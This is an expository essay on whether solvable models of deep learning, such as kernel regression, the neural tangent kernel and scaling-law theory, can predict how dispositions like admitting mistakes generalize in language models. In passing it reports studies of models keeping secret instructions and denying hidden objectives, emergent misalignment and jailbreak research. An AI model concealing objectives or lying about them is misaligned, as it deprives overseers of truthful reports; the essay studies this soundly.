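# Whether Solvable Models of Deep Learning Can Say How Learned Dispositions Generalize

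## Solvable models and learned dispositions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the targets in a set of examples. Generalization is how the network behaves on inputs outside that set, and it is mostly what matters after training. Nobody can work out with pen and paper how the networks in commercial use will generalize, but this is possible for some simplified networks and for a few older statistical methods that resemble them. A solvable model is a learning system whose training and final predictions follow from a formula. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare such models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solve in full and then use to build intuition about messier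 systems.

People concerned with the safety of AI systems usually worry about conduct, such as whether a chatbot tells the truth or admits its mistakes. Suppose a company trains a language model on coding tasks to admit when its code is wrong. Will the same model admit when it has given wrong medical advice? This is also a question about generalization, though it sounds very different from the ones theorists solve. We need to define some terms from both fields before we can ask whether the theory helps answer it.

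### Models with formulas

The simplest solvable model is linear regression on fixed features. A feature is a number computed from the input x, and φ(x) stands for the whole list of them. The model's output is a weighted sum,

f(x) = w·φ(x),

and training chooses only the weights w. The features may depend on x in any complicated way. The algebra works because the output is linear in w, and Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, observe that the vast majority of solvable models of neural network training share this property. In ridge regression one picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λ|w|² on large weights. The answer is w = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy, where Φ is a table with the features of one training example in each row, y is the list of targets and I is the identity matrix.

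The same prediction has a second form in which the weights drop out. Define the kernel K(x', x) = φ(x')·φ(x), a single number for each pair of inputs. Then

f(x') = k(x')ᵀ (M + λI)⁻¹ y,

where k(x') lists the kernel between the new input x' and each training input, and M is the table of kernel values among the training inputs themselves. This is kernel ridge regression. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, an explainer for AI safety researchers, describes it as a weighted average of the labels of nearby data points, with the kernel deciding what counts as near. (Roughly an average: some of the weights can be negative.)

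A toy version of the coding question illustrates the formula. Each situation has three features: whether the model's last answer was wrong, whether the subject is code, and whether the subject is medicine. A coding mistake is then (1, 1, 0) and a medical mistake is (1, 0, 1). An output of 1 means that the model admits a mistake, and 0 means that it doesn't. Suppose the only training example is the coding mistake, with target 1, and the penalty approaches zero. The kernel of the coding mistake with itself is 2 and with the medical mistake is 1, so the prediction for the medical mistake is 1/2. Adding a second training example, a correct piece of code (0, 1, 0) with target 0, raises that prediction to 1. The contrast between wrong and correct code puts all the weight on "wrong" and none on "code", so admitting mistakes generalizes fully from code to medicine. Real networks don't have such tidy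 features, but this kind of answer is useful because it gives a numerical prediction for an input unlike the training inputs before anyone trains a model.

In a random-feature model, the features come from a network's hidden layer, which is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the last, linear layer. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) use a model of this type as an intermediate step in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. With P random functions, the kernel for two inputs is the average, over the functions, of the product of each function's values at those inputs. As P grows, this random average converges to a fixed kernel by the law of large numbers. Theorists like the model because it has a size as well as a quantity of data, so they can calculate how much a shortage of either hurts performance. This is how Atanasov and colleagues recover scaling laws, the power-law formulas for how average loss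 falls as models and datasets grow.

The deep linear network drops the assumption of linearity in the parameters. It is a stack of matrices,

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x,

and since a product of matrices is just another matrix, the stack can represent nothing that a single layer could not. Its training is another matter, because each matrix multiplies the others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found starting weights from which the training of a network with one hidden layer splits into separate strands. Each strand tracks one pattern linking inputs to outputs, of strength s, and has two weights a and b that obey

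τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The product ab starts near zero, sits on a plateau, then climbs steeply to s. The wait is proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the network picks up strong patterns before weak ones. The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs as well as the special starting weights, although simulations from small random weights came out close to it.

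### How one example changes the answer to another

Ordinary networks are linear neither in their inputs nor in their parameters, and they have no fixed features. Over a single small training step, however, the network's gradient does the same job. Write ∇f(x) for the list of derivatives of the output at x with respect to every parameter. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is

K(x', x) = ∇f(x')·∇f(x).

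For a model that is linear in its weights, ∇f(x) is simply φ(x), and this is the old kernel again.

The formula for one step takes three lines. Let the loss on an example (x, y) be half the squared error, ½(y − f(x))². A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters by η(y − f(x))∇f(x). To first order, the output at some other input x' changes by the dot product of ∇f(x') with that parameter change. Putting the two together,

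Δf(x') ≈ η × K(x', x) × (y − f(x)).

In words: the learning rate, times the kernel, times the error at x. What the approximation leaves out is of order η².

If the toy model starts with all weights at zero and η = 0.1, its initial error on the coding mistake is 1. One step on that mistake raises its output by 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 and the output for the medical mistake by 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. The error is then 0.8, so the next step adds 0.16 and 0.08. With more steps, the two outputs approach 1 and 1/2, the same values that kernel regression gave.

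Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the derivation to models that output probabilities. The kernel remains, the error becomes the gap between the predicted probabilities and the target, and a third factor keeps the probabilities adding up to one. In Ren's example, a network classifies handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 raises the probability the network gives to "4" for a picture of a 9, but hardly changes its output for a picture of a 0, which looks nothing like a 4.

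The calculation is more complicated for a language model. At each point, the model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, so the kernel between two inputs is a square table with a row and a column for every token. A reply is also a sequence of tokens, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests, handles this by analyzing only the first token. That may be enough for a reply that opens with "yes" or "no", but it would miss an admission in the third paragraph of a code review.

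In language models, the kernel may match everyday similarity less well than the digits suggest. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, trained models further on individual samples and measured how other outputs changed. Ideally, a sample would have less effect on the output for another input the further apart the two are in meaning, but they found violations of this in both simple image networks and a modern language model. So to find out how much a lesson about code will affect medical advice, someone has to measure it on the model in question rather than judge by how alike the two subjects seem.

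### Fixed kernels and feature learning

The one-step formula holds at every step of training, but adding up thousands of steps is only easy if K stays the same throughout. Jacot and colleagues proved that it does in the limit of infinitely wide layers, under a particular scaling of the weights. Training on squared error then amounts to kernel regression with the NTK, so the starting network determines how everything it learns will generalize. In a network of finite width, the kernel changes as the parameters change. Training that changes the internal representation, and with it the kernel, is called feature learning. Simon and colleagues describe how the same network can train either with a nearly fixed kernel (the "lazy" regime) or with feature learning (the "rich" regime). In an experiment they reproduce from earlier work, a network of 200 hidden neurons is trained to imitate a smaller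 one. When its output is multiplied by 30, the weights barely move while the loss falls, but with a multiplier of 0.1 they grow and line up with the features of the smaller network.

The toy model shows why this matters for predicting behavior. Suppose each of its three weights is a product of two, a·b, which makes the model a very small deep linear network, and every a and b starts at 0.1. The kernel now multiplies each feature's contribution by a² + b². At the start, the kernel of the coding mistake with itself is 0.04 and with the medical mistake 0.02, so half the effect of training on one carries over to the other, as before. The network is then trained on the wrong and the right piece of code until it fits both. The two weights for "wrong" end near 1, those for "code" near 0, and both kernel values near 2. Further training on a coding mistake would now carry over almost fully to the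 medical mistake, but a forecast based on the starting kernel would put the carry-over at about half its true size.

Ren's explanations rest on a weaker assumption than a fixed kernel, that the ranking of inputs by how much a given example affects them stays about the same. In the digit network, this ranking was unsettled for the first thirty passes through the data but fairly stable afterward, even though the size of the kernel kept changing a good deal.

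### What a disposition is

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. This stage usually includes supervised fine-tuning on examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, and training makes those that earn high reward more likely.

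A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones absent from training. Admitting mistakes is a useful example because Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured it carefully in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* Their main task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine four given numbers to reach a target. They started with a small language model already fine-tuned to report its failures, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions but not reports. They ran this training 20 times, changing only the random seed. The resulting models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent.

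Those figures show the difference between a disposition and a capability, which is what a model can do at its best. The 20 models were about equally good at the puzzles, so an accuracy test would hardly have distinguished them. A disposition also differs from a single output, since one frank admission might be luck. It should be measured as a rate over many prompts, preferably including some of a new kind.

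A disposition is harder to distinguish from a goal, which is an outcome that a system chooses its actions to bring about. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* borrows a standard example, an agent trained in a video game where a coin always lies at the end of the level. The agent might be seeking the coin or the end of the level, and its behavior in training looks the same either way. Similarly, a model that admits coding mistakes could be aiming to be honest or to please a user who seems to expect a confession, or it may have no aim at all. Feng and colleagues found that inserting the paragraph break that preceded failure reports in the training examples made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Also adding a message that a checker had found the answer incorrect did not further improve consistency. At least in this setting, the admissions look more like a habit tied to formatting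 than a commitment to candor, though with other tasks and formats the weak point lay elsewhere. So we can ask how a disposition generalizes without first deciding whether a goal lies behind it.

Dispositions can generalize far beyond the training data. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answers a school-level question and then says truthfully whether the answer was right. Every question appears twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one, and this contrast has the same role as the correct code in the toy model. They then gave the model long tasks with a secret instruction, such as booking flights on only one airline even though it was far more expensive, and told it to keep the instruction confidential. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a hidden objective, while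 the fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, with a false confession rate of 0 to 1 percent. The training worked less well for questions about whether the model had done anything harmful, and the model still carried out its secret instructions as often as before. Unwelcome dispositions can also generalize. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task leads to many kinds of harmful behavior.

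Li and colleagues call part of this generalization surprising, and they discovered it by running the experiment. A theory would have to predict it beforehand. In the one-step formula, let x be a coding prompt that the model has just answered wrongly, x' a medical one, and f a score for how likely the model is to admit the mistake. The training data contain the targets, and the starting answers and the kernel K(x', x) can be computed from the model before training. If the kernel stayed fixed during training, these would be enough to calculate how training on coding prompts affects the model's medical advice.

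Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model generates the replies it trains on, so they are not available before training starts. Feng and colleagues saved a model halfway through its training and continued from that state ten times, changing only the random sampling of later replies. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the ten copies ended up admitting between 11 and 88 percent of their failures. Most of the tests showed much less spread, and some other model families did not show the large variation in smaller trials. Still, the best possible forecast for some dispositions may be a range of outcomes.

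How much a behavior varies between runs depends partly on how fully the training data determine it. When the phrase "Thanks for the question" appeared in the training examples without any cue for when to use it, its frequency after retraining ranged from 0 to 90 percent. When a marker in the prompt determined when to use it, 19 of 20 runs got it perfectly right at the end of training. Feng and colleagues would like to know which behaviors will vary in this way before a large training run begins. For the model that learned to admit its coding mistakes, and for any other disposition, the question is then what one can predict about behavior on inputs unlike the training inputs, given the training data and the model before training.

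## The claim of relevance, the objection, and what would count as a constraint

Predicting a disposition before training would require a theory of training. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It would use the equations of training to derive numbers that experiments can check. Solvable models are one of their five lines of evidence. The others are simplifying limits such as infinite width, empirical laws such as scaling laws, a growing understanding of training settings, and regularities that recur across very different networks. They also want the theory to be useful, including by "providing rigorous foundations for AI safety work".

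### What theorists claim for safety

Simon and colleagues think that some regulation of AI will probably be necessary, and that it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe. They suggest that a theory identifying the important variables in large models could provide the clarity that oversight and control need. This is plausible in general, since a speed limit would be useless without a way to measure speed, but how much the theory would help depends on which variables it identifies. Scaling laws describe average loss, which would be of little use to a regulator who wants chatbots to admit their mistakes.

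A more specific suggestion is that theory could support mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the internal mechanisms behind a trained network's behavior. Researchers in that field often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activations, or that only a small part of the network matters for a given input. Theorists could work out when such assumptions hold and how the mechanisms form during training. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a finding that in several chat models, a single direction in the activations predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off. Someone who could calculate how a set of training examples will move that direction could forecast whether the model will refuse. So far, though, this is a division of labor that Simon and colleagues hope for,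 not a result.

Imbue, an AI company that funds Simon's research, published an interview with Simon and Kunin alongside the paper. The interview comes closest to the question of dispositions when Kunin compares training a network to designing a bridge. An engineer decides the bridge's shape directly, and civil engineering explains when it might fall. Someone who trains a network chooses the data, the architecture and the settings, and training turns these into a model. Kunin wants a theory that connects those choices to the final product. If that product includes dispositions, such as whether the model admits its mistakes, safety researchers need such a theory.

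However, Simon and colleagues concede that their theory is a long way from such matters. They divide the study of deep learning into physics, biology and psychology, where psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. Learning mechanics is the physics, "the farthest from model psychology", and interpretability is the biology that connects the two. In the interview, Simon said that it is very difficult to explain cognition from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. Even if he is right, psychologists learned a good deal about memory without atomic physics. The comparison gives a reason to expect that learning mechanics will matter somewhere, but leaves open whether it will settle anything about personality or goals.

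People working on AI safety have made a bolder claim. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* discusses inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to one of the many solutions that fit the data. If only a few of those solutions are well aligned, developers need to understand these biases to choose data and rewards that produce a well-aligned one. Levine makes the underlying point that two networks with equally low loss can act differently on inputs unlike any in training, depending on which algorithm each has learned. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) adds that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, so they too depend on how a network generalizes from data.

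This is a better argument for relevance than the one about regulation because it is about generalization itself. But it is an argument for understanding inductive biases by any means, and much of its supporters' hope rests on singular learning theory, which relates generalization to the geometry of the set of parameters that fit the data. *SLT for AI Safety* lists the neural tangent kernel among several "important but mostly isolated ideas" in deep learning theory. It also cautions that even success with singular learning theory would not by itself guarantee safety.

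Theorists at Harvard's Kempner Institute have claimed less. Cengiz Pehlevan, a co-author of the work on regression and scaling laws described earlier, is on its associate faculty. A Kempner Institute article about a conference talk by its co-director quotes him on the aim of his group's scaling work, which is to carry the best training settings over from one model size to another. The institute's *2025 Kempner Annual Report* (2026) divides its science of AI into four areas (engineering, algorithm design, mathematical theory and interpretability), none of which is alignment. A 2026 paper on the Pehlevan Group's *Publications* page has "alignment" in its title, but there the word means the match between pretraining and test tasks. A Kempner Institute list (2026) also includes Pehlevan's preprint on a failure of safeguards, *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, written with Indranil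 Halder and Annesya Banerjee. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse.) None of this is a claim that solvable models will show how values generalize, or a denial of it. Two other Harvard theorists, Alexander Atanasov and Blake Bordelon, are co-authors of Simon and Kunin, which does make the safety claims.

### The objection

Many people who work on AI safety doubt that any of this bears on the systems they worry about. Their main reason can take the form of a short argument:

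1. How a language model's dispositions generalize depends on its goals, its persona and its post-training. (A persona is a cluster of dispositions that a model expresses together, as if they belonged to one character.)
2. Solvable models contain no goals, no personas and no post-training.
3. Therefore, solvable models cannot tell us how a language model's dispositions generalize.

The second premise is right about goals and personas, since nothing in f(x) = w·φ(x) represents either. It is less clearly right about post-training. Supervised fine-tuning is ordinary gradient descent on new examples, starting from the pretrained parameters, and kernel regression with the network's own tangent kernel models that process. The model may be a bad one, depending on whether fine-tuning is close enough to linear, which has to be measured. There is also direct evidence on why narrow fine-tuning changes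 personas and on what we can learn from theory about reward and hidden goals, and this evidence could weaken or strengthen either premise.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a formula can limit a system's behavior without having a term for everything in it. For example, heat passes through a metal wall at a rate proportional to the temperature difference between its two sides. This formula has no terms for pistons, valves or fuel. Yet if a cylinder's walls can carry away at most 20 kilowatts before the metal softens, no engine built around that cylinder can safely shed 30 kilowatts through its walls. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares AI to steam engines, which people had to understand scientifically before they could prevent disasters.

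The one-step formula for learning can limit behavior in the same way. It multiplies the learning rate and the error by the kernel, and the kernel, as a dot product of two gradients, is never larger than the product of their lengths:

|K(x', x)| ≤ √(K(x, x) × K(x', x')).

In the toy model that learns to admit mistakes, the coding mistake and the medical mistake each have a kernel value of 2 with themselves. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 1, a step on the coding mistake can therefore change the medical output by at most 0.2. The actual change was 0.1. A bound of the same form holds for a small step in a network with billions of parameters, whether or not the network has goals.

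The formula also partly accounts for personas. Suppose a language model expresses one candid persona in both coding and medicine, and the same parameters produce it in both. Training on coding mistakes will then change parameters that the medical answers depend on. The gradients for the coding and medical answers will overlap, so K(x', x) will be large. Measuring the kernel in that model therefore captures the persona's effect without requiring a definition of a persona.

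This reply works only if the kernel comes from the language model in question. An engineer can use the heat formula because she can measure the thickness and temperature of a real wall. The toy model's kernel came from three invented features, so the calculation can't show that a real model will carry candor over from code to medicine. It also covers only a single step, and the kernel may change over a training run. So the objection doesn't prove that solvable models are irrelevant, but theorists still have to show that the quantities in their formulas can be measured in language models and that they limit what those models do.

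### The record so far

Another reason for doubt is that the theory has had few practical uses. I think this is harder to answer than the objections about goals or personas. Josh Albrecht, a co-founder of Imbue, told Simon and Kunin in the interview that theory had a reputation among practitioners for being "kind of useless or pointless". Simon and colleagues reply with a list of uses, including scaling laws, new optimizers and rules for choosing training settings.

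The best known of those rules comes from the maximal update parameterization, a way of scaling networks. Training a large model many times to find a good learning rate is too expensive, so engineers would like to find one on a small model and reuse it. With the standard scaling, the best rate falls as the network gets wider. With the maximal update parameterization, it stays nearly constant, so the small model's rate carries over. This is a real success, although engineers can also find such rules by experiment or rough calculation, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain how well the method works. The method helps developers train a model well, but it has no bearing on whether the model will be honest.

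Much of the other work explains facts that experimenters already knew. Simon said in the interview that people who train large models usually notice a regular relationship between two quantities first, and a theorist then finds a reason for it. Scaling laws are still at the first stage. Researchers measure the exponents carefully, but according to Simon and colleagues, no theory can reliably predict them in realistic settings. Explaining a known fact can be good science, but it is weak evidence that the theory would have predicted an unknown one, because a theorist who knows the answer can keep adjusting the assumptions until they produce it.

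The theory is also of little help to an auditor examining one particular network, because learning mechanics mostly describes coarse statistics and average cases. The 20 models that Feng and colleagues trained differed only in their random seed, yet they admitted very different shares of their failures. A theory could predict the average share perfectly and still be badly wrong about the one model that a company releases. Data attribution, which is on Simon and colleagues' list, is a partial exception. It traces a model's outputs to the training examples that influenced them, and some of its methods apply to a particular model because they use the tangent kernel of the trained network itself.

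### Four grades of result

A result constrains behavior if it uses quantities measurable beforehand to rule out something that might otherwise have been observed. Results that theorists offer as relevant to safety vary widely in how close they come to doing this. The table sorts them into four grades, with an invented example of each for a model trained to admit its coding mistakes.

| Grade | What it takes | Invented example | Does it constrain? |
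|---|---|---|---|
| Tested prediction | Someone calculates a result for a language model, then observes the behavior and compares | The kernel gives an admission rate of 60 to 70 percent for medical mistakes, and the fine-tuned model lands in that range | Yes |
| Checkable theorem | A proof whose conditions someone can verify in a language model | If the kernel changes by less than 5 percent in training, the medical admission rate can rise by at most 10 points | Yes, where the conditions hold |
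| Possibility proof | A proof that some learning system shows the behavior | In one small network, training on code makes medical admissions rarer | No |
| Analogy | A resemblance between a solvable model and a language model | Deep linear networks learn in sudden steps, so candor may also appear suddenly | No |

A tested prediction has to be able to fail. Someone who adjusts a kernel until it matches the admission rates of an already fine-tuned model has only described those rates. The prediction should also do better than a simple guess, such as that the model will treat medical mistakes exactly as it treats coding ones. It doesn't have to be a single number. A forecast that Feng and colleagues' models would admit between 20 and 95 percent of their failures would have been vague, but it would have ruled out a model that never admits any.

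A theorem constrains only the models that meet its conditions. The fixed-kernel theorem of Jacot and colleagues requires infinitely wide layers, which no language model has, so on its own it constrains none of them. A bound on how far the predictions can drift when the kernel changes by a given amount could constrain a language model, because anyone with access to the model can measure that change.

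Possibility proofs often contain a phrase such as "for a large enough network", with no indication of how large. Levine discusses a similar case from game theory. FairBot is a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove from that program's source code that it will cooperate too. A practical version looks only for proofs up to a certain length. Two copies of it will cooperate if that limit is high enough, but how high is an open problem. Levine hopes for an explicit figure, which would turn the result "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Until there is one, nobody can use the theorem to determine whether two actual programs with limited computing time will cooperate.

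A possibility proof can still refute a claim that something never happens. Levine cites a proof that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. Fitting the training data perfectly is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network has learned anything that applies to new data.

An analogy can be hard to recognize when it comes with a mechanism. The essay on the sharp left turn describes evidence that networks learn a series of separate skills, starting with the most useful, which would explain why loss falls as a power law. It infers that a network is unlikely to find a "simple core of intelligence" late in training, since it would have learned anything so small much earlier. But in this account the order depends on how much a skill helps lower the loss, so a small skill that seldom helps with the training data could still come late.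 The essay also acknowledges that the hypothesis needs more evidence. The inference would become a prediction if someone could list a language model's skills and say in advance when each will appear.

The safety benefits that Simon and colleagues describe have no grade because they are hopes for a theory that doesn't exist yet. The grades also don't measure the quality of the mathematics. A deep theorem about infinitely wide networks may constrain a language model less than a crude calculation that someone has tested on that model.

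### Putting behavior into the definitions

Theorists could also begin with the behavior they want and ask what it would take to guarantee it. This is the approach of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*. They build on PAC learning (for "probably approximately correct"), a standard framework for asking how many examples a learner needs before its performance on them is a good guide to its performance on new ones. Ordinary PAC learning has a single loss function and a single distribution of examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a whole population of requirements, each with its own loss function ℓ, its own distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for how much loss is acceptable. The goal of what they call Aligned-PAC learning is a model h that makes

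P[ E ℓ(h, x) > τ ]

as small as possible. Here E is the average over situations x from D, and P is the probability over requirements drawn at random from the population. In words, this is the chance that the model violates a randomly chosen requirement.

One requirement might be that a model conceals at most 5 percent of its coding mistakes, and another might set the same limit for medical mistakes. Reducing the first figure from 5 percent to zero would not make up for failing the second requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Its average score can improve because it gets better at predicting how people drift on wide roads, even as it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards, which a separate requirement for hazards would reveal.

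They then define a "mis-alignment gap". Each requirement is scored by the square of the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The gap is the average score over the whole population of requirements minus the average over those used in training. If a model meets all its training requirements but exceeds the threshold by 0.4 on a quarter of the population, the gap is 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04. A small gap isn't reassuring by itself, because a model that misses every requirement by the same amount has a gap of zero.

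To estimate the gap to within ε, an evaluator needs a number of fresh requirements proportional to 1/ε², and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can do better in general. A simpler test accepts the model only if it passes every requirement in a random sample. Suppose the evaluator draws 120 requirements and tries each in 35 fresh situations, for 4,200 trials in all. By Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula, a model that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 5 percent of all requirements has less than a 5 percent chance of passing.

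This theorem assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1, that the model stays fixed during testing, and that the evaluator draws requirements and situations independently. The evaluator can ensure all three. The theorem assumes nothing about how the model was produced, so it holds even if the model has a persona, a history of reinforcement learning or a hidden goal. But the guarantee covers only the population of requirements that somebody wrote down, so it doesn't cover medical advice if nobody thought to include it. And because the guarantee comes from testing a finished model, a developer can't use it to work out which training data will produce candor.

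Predicting that is harder, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave it open. Their method for meeting the training requirements trains a series of models, each time putting more weight on the requirements that the latest model violates, and then picks one of the models at random for each use. It assumes that ordinary training finds a good enough model for every weighting. Even then, the proof covers only the requirements used in training. They mention a simple bound for unseen requirements when the number of possible models is finite, but such bounds can be very loose. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. By the standard calculation, guaranteeing that the rate of violations in training is within 0.1 of the true rate for every setting would take more than 500 billion training requirements.

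The bound is so loose because it doesn't use information about which solutions training tends to find, which is almost entirely what solvable models describe. For the toy model, kernel regression can answer the question that Aligned-PAC learning leaves open. Say the training requirement is a squared error of at most 0.1 on coding mistakes, and the unseen requirement is the same for medical mistakes. A model trained only on the coding mistake meets the first requirement perfectly but outputs 1/2 for the medical mistake, a squared error of 0.25, so it fails the second. If the correct piece of code is added to the training data, the output is 1 and the model meets both. Anyone can calculate these results before training starts. To constrain a language model in the same way, someone would have to do the calculation with a kernel measured in that model, then check whether the model behaves as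 predicted.

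## What a scaling law for average loss leaves open

Theorists already make forecasts of this kind for one quantity, the average loss. They measure the kernel of an untrained network, calculate how its loss should fall, and then check the calculation by training the network. But average loss covers everything a model does, of which admitting mistakes is a tiny part.

### From modes to a power law

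The calculation splits the target into modes, which are eigenfunctions of the kernel. Each mode is a pattern of outputs across the inputs. If the kernel is fixed and the model's errors follow this pattern, each training step shrinks all of them by the same fraction. The mode's eigenvalue, λ, sets how fast the errors shrink.

The toy model that learns to admit mistakes has two modes when it trains on a coding mistake and a medical mistake together. Each mistake has a kernel value of 2 with itself and 1 with the other. In the first mode, the errors on the two examples are equal, so training on each example reduces the error on the other, and the eigenvalue is 2 + 1 = 3. In the second, the errors are opposite, so training on each example increases the error on the other, and the eigenvalue is 2 − 1 = 1. The model therefore learns a general tendency to admit mistakes three times as fast as it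 learns a difference between the two subjects.

Suppose the targets are 1 for the coding mistake and 0 for the medical one, so the model should admit only coding mistakes. The general tendency and the difference each make up half of this target. Because the model learns the general half sooner, its output for the medical mistake rises to about 0.19 before falling back toward zero. We can calculate this temporary rise before training starts.

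With very small steps, the fraction of a mode's error that remains at time t is e^(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The model has learned 90 percent of the mode when this fraction reaches 0.1, at t = 2.3/λ. That happens at time 4.6 for a mode with eigenvalue 0.5, and at time 460 for one with eigenvalue 0.005. The average squared error is a sum over modes,

L(t) = Σ c_k e^(−2λ_k t),

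where c_k is what mode k contributes before training.

Each term in the sum falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. The power law comes from having very many modes, each weaker than the last. Say that the kth eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−b) and the kth contribution to k^(−a). The time needed to learn mode k is then proportional to k^b, so by time t the model has learned roughly the first t^(1/b) modes. The contributions of all the later modes add up to something proportional to

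t^(−(a−1)/b).

If a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, the exponent is 0.4, and training ten times as long cuts the loss to 40 percent of its earlier value. The derivation yields a power law because it assumes power laws, but measurements of kernels on real datasets roughly match that assumption.

### Two solvable models and their tests

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, add limits on model size and data. Their random-feature model uses only N random mixtures of the features that make up the target, and it trains on P examples. For each mode they derive a transfer function, the average fraction of the mode that the model has not yet learned at time t. This is e^(−λt) again when features and data are unlimited, but it levels off above zero when either is limited, because the model has too few features or examples to learn the mode fully.

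Adding up the modes gives a power law in each resource. Except on very easy tasks, the exponent is a − 1 for both model size and data, and (a − 1)/b for training time. With the values above, and if nothing else limited the loss, ten times as many features would cut it to 32 percent of its previous value, while ten times the training time would cut it to 40 percent. To balance the two, a developer with a growing budget would need to increase training time faster than model size. Experimenters had already seen a small asymmetry of this kind in language models.

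Bordelon and colleagues tested the theory on real data by having networks sort a large collection of small images into animate and inanimate objects. They measured the kernels of untrained networks and found b to be about 2 and a − 1 about 0.15. From these values they predicted that the loss would fall as C^(−0.05), where C is the total computation. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. Networks with fixed kernels followed the prediction closely, but the loss fell substantially faster in ordinary networks, whose kernels changed a good deal during training.

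Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, then built a solvable model, essentially a two-layer linear network, whose kernel also changes during training. With a fixed kernel, the exponent for training time is r = (a − 1)/b. They call a task hard if r is below 1, meaning that fitting the target exactly with the starting kernel would take weights whose squares add up to infinity. On hard tasks, feature learning raises the exponent from r to 2r/(1 + r), so an exponent of 0.4 becomes 0.57. On easier tasks, it can lower the loss but does not change the exponent.

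The new exponents matched those of ordinary networks that learned either wavy functions on a circle or handwritten digits. On the animate and inanimate objects, the loss followed the prediction at first, then fell faster than predicted. Bordelon and colleagues suggest that real networks may build features that are not combinations of their starting ones, which their model doesn't allow.

They hope that explaining scaling laws will help people design better architectures and datasets, and offer insight into the "failure modes and limitations" of deep learning. The later paper adds better optimizers and better ways to choose and order training data to this list. It also proposes comparing architectures by their fixed kernels, which could let developers skip most of the training. In the model, whichever architecture does better with a fixed kernel also does better with feature learning, though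 Bordelon and colleagues say that this needs more testing. Apart from insight into failure modes and limitations, these are all ways to reach a lower loss.

Simon and colleagues said that no theory could reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have since predicted one of them for small language models. They think theories with fixed kernels offer limited guidance about such models, so they start from the text instead. Tokens that are n places apart are correlated, but the correlation weakens as n^(−β). With P tokens of training text, random noise of size P^(−1/2) hides any correlation weaker than that, so the model can use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). Each extension of the context reduces the uncertainty about the next token, and what remains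 above the floor falls as n^(−γ). Together, these give a loss above the floor that is proportional to

P^(−γ/(2β)).

In a collection of simple stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, for a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the measured losses within the margin of error over most of the range. But Cagnetta and colleagues had to train language models to estimate γ, so the predictions don't come from counting words alone. The tests also covered useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens.

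Other 2026 extensions stay closer to the older solvable models. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives exponents for two types of shallow network that learn features. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) concerns a model that predicts each token from the one before it.

### Equal loss, different behavior

A language model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. Suppose that admitting mistakes depends on one token in 100,000, and that a model with the wrong disposition has a loss 3 nats higher on that token. The token is then about 20 times less likely, enough to cut the chance of an admission from 90 percent to under 5. But the average loss rises by only 3/100,000 = 0.00003 nats. For a model 1 nat above the floor whose loss falls with an exponent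 of 0.185, about 0.016 percent more training text would offset this increase.

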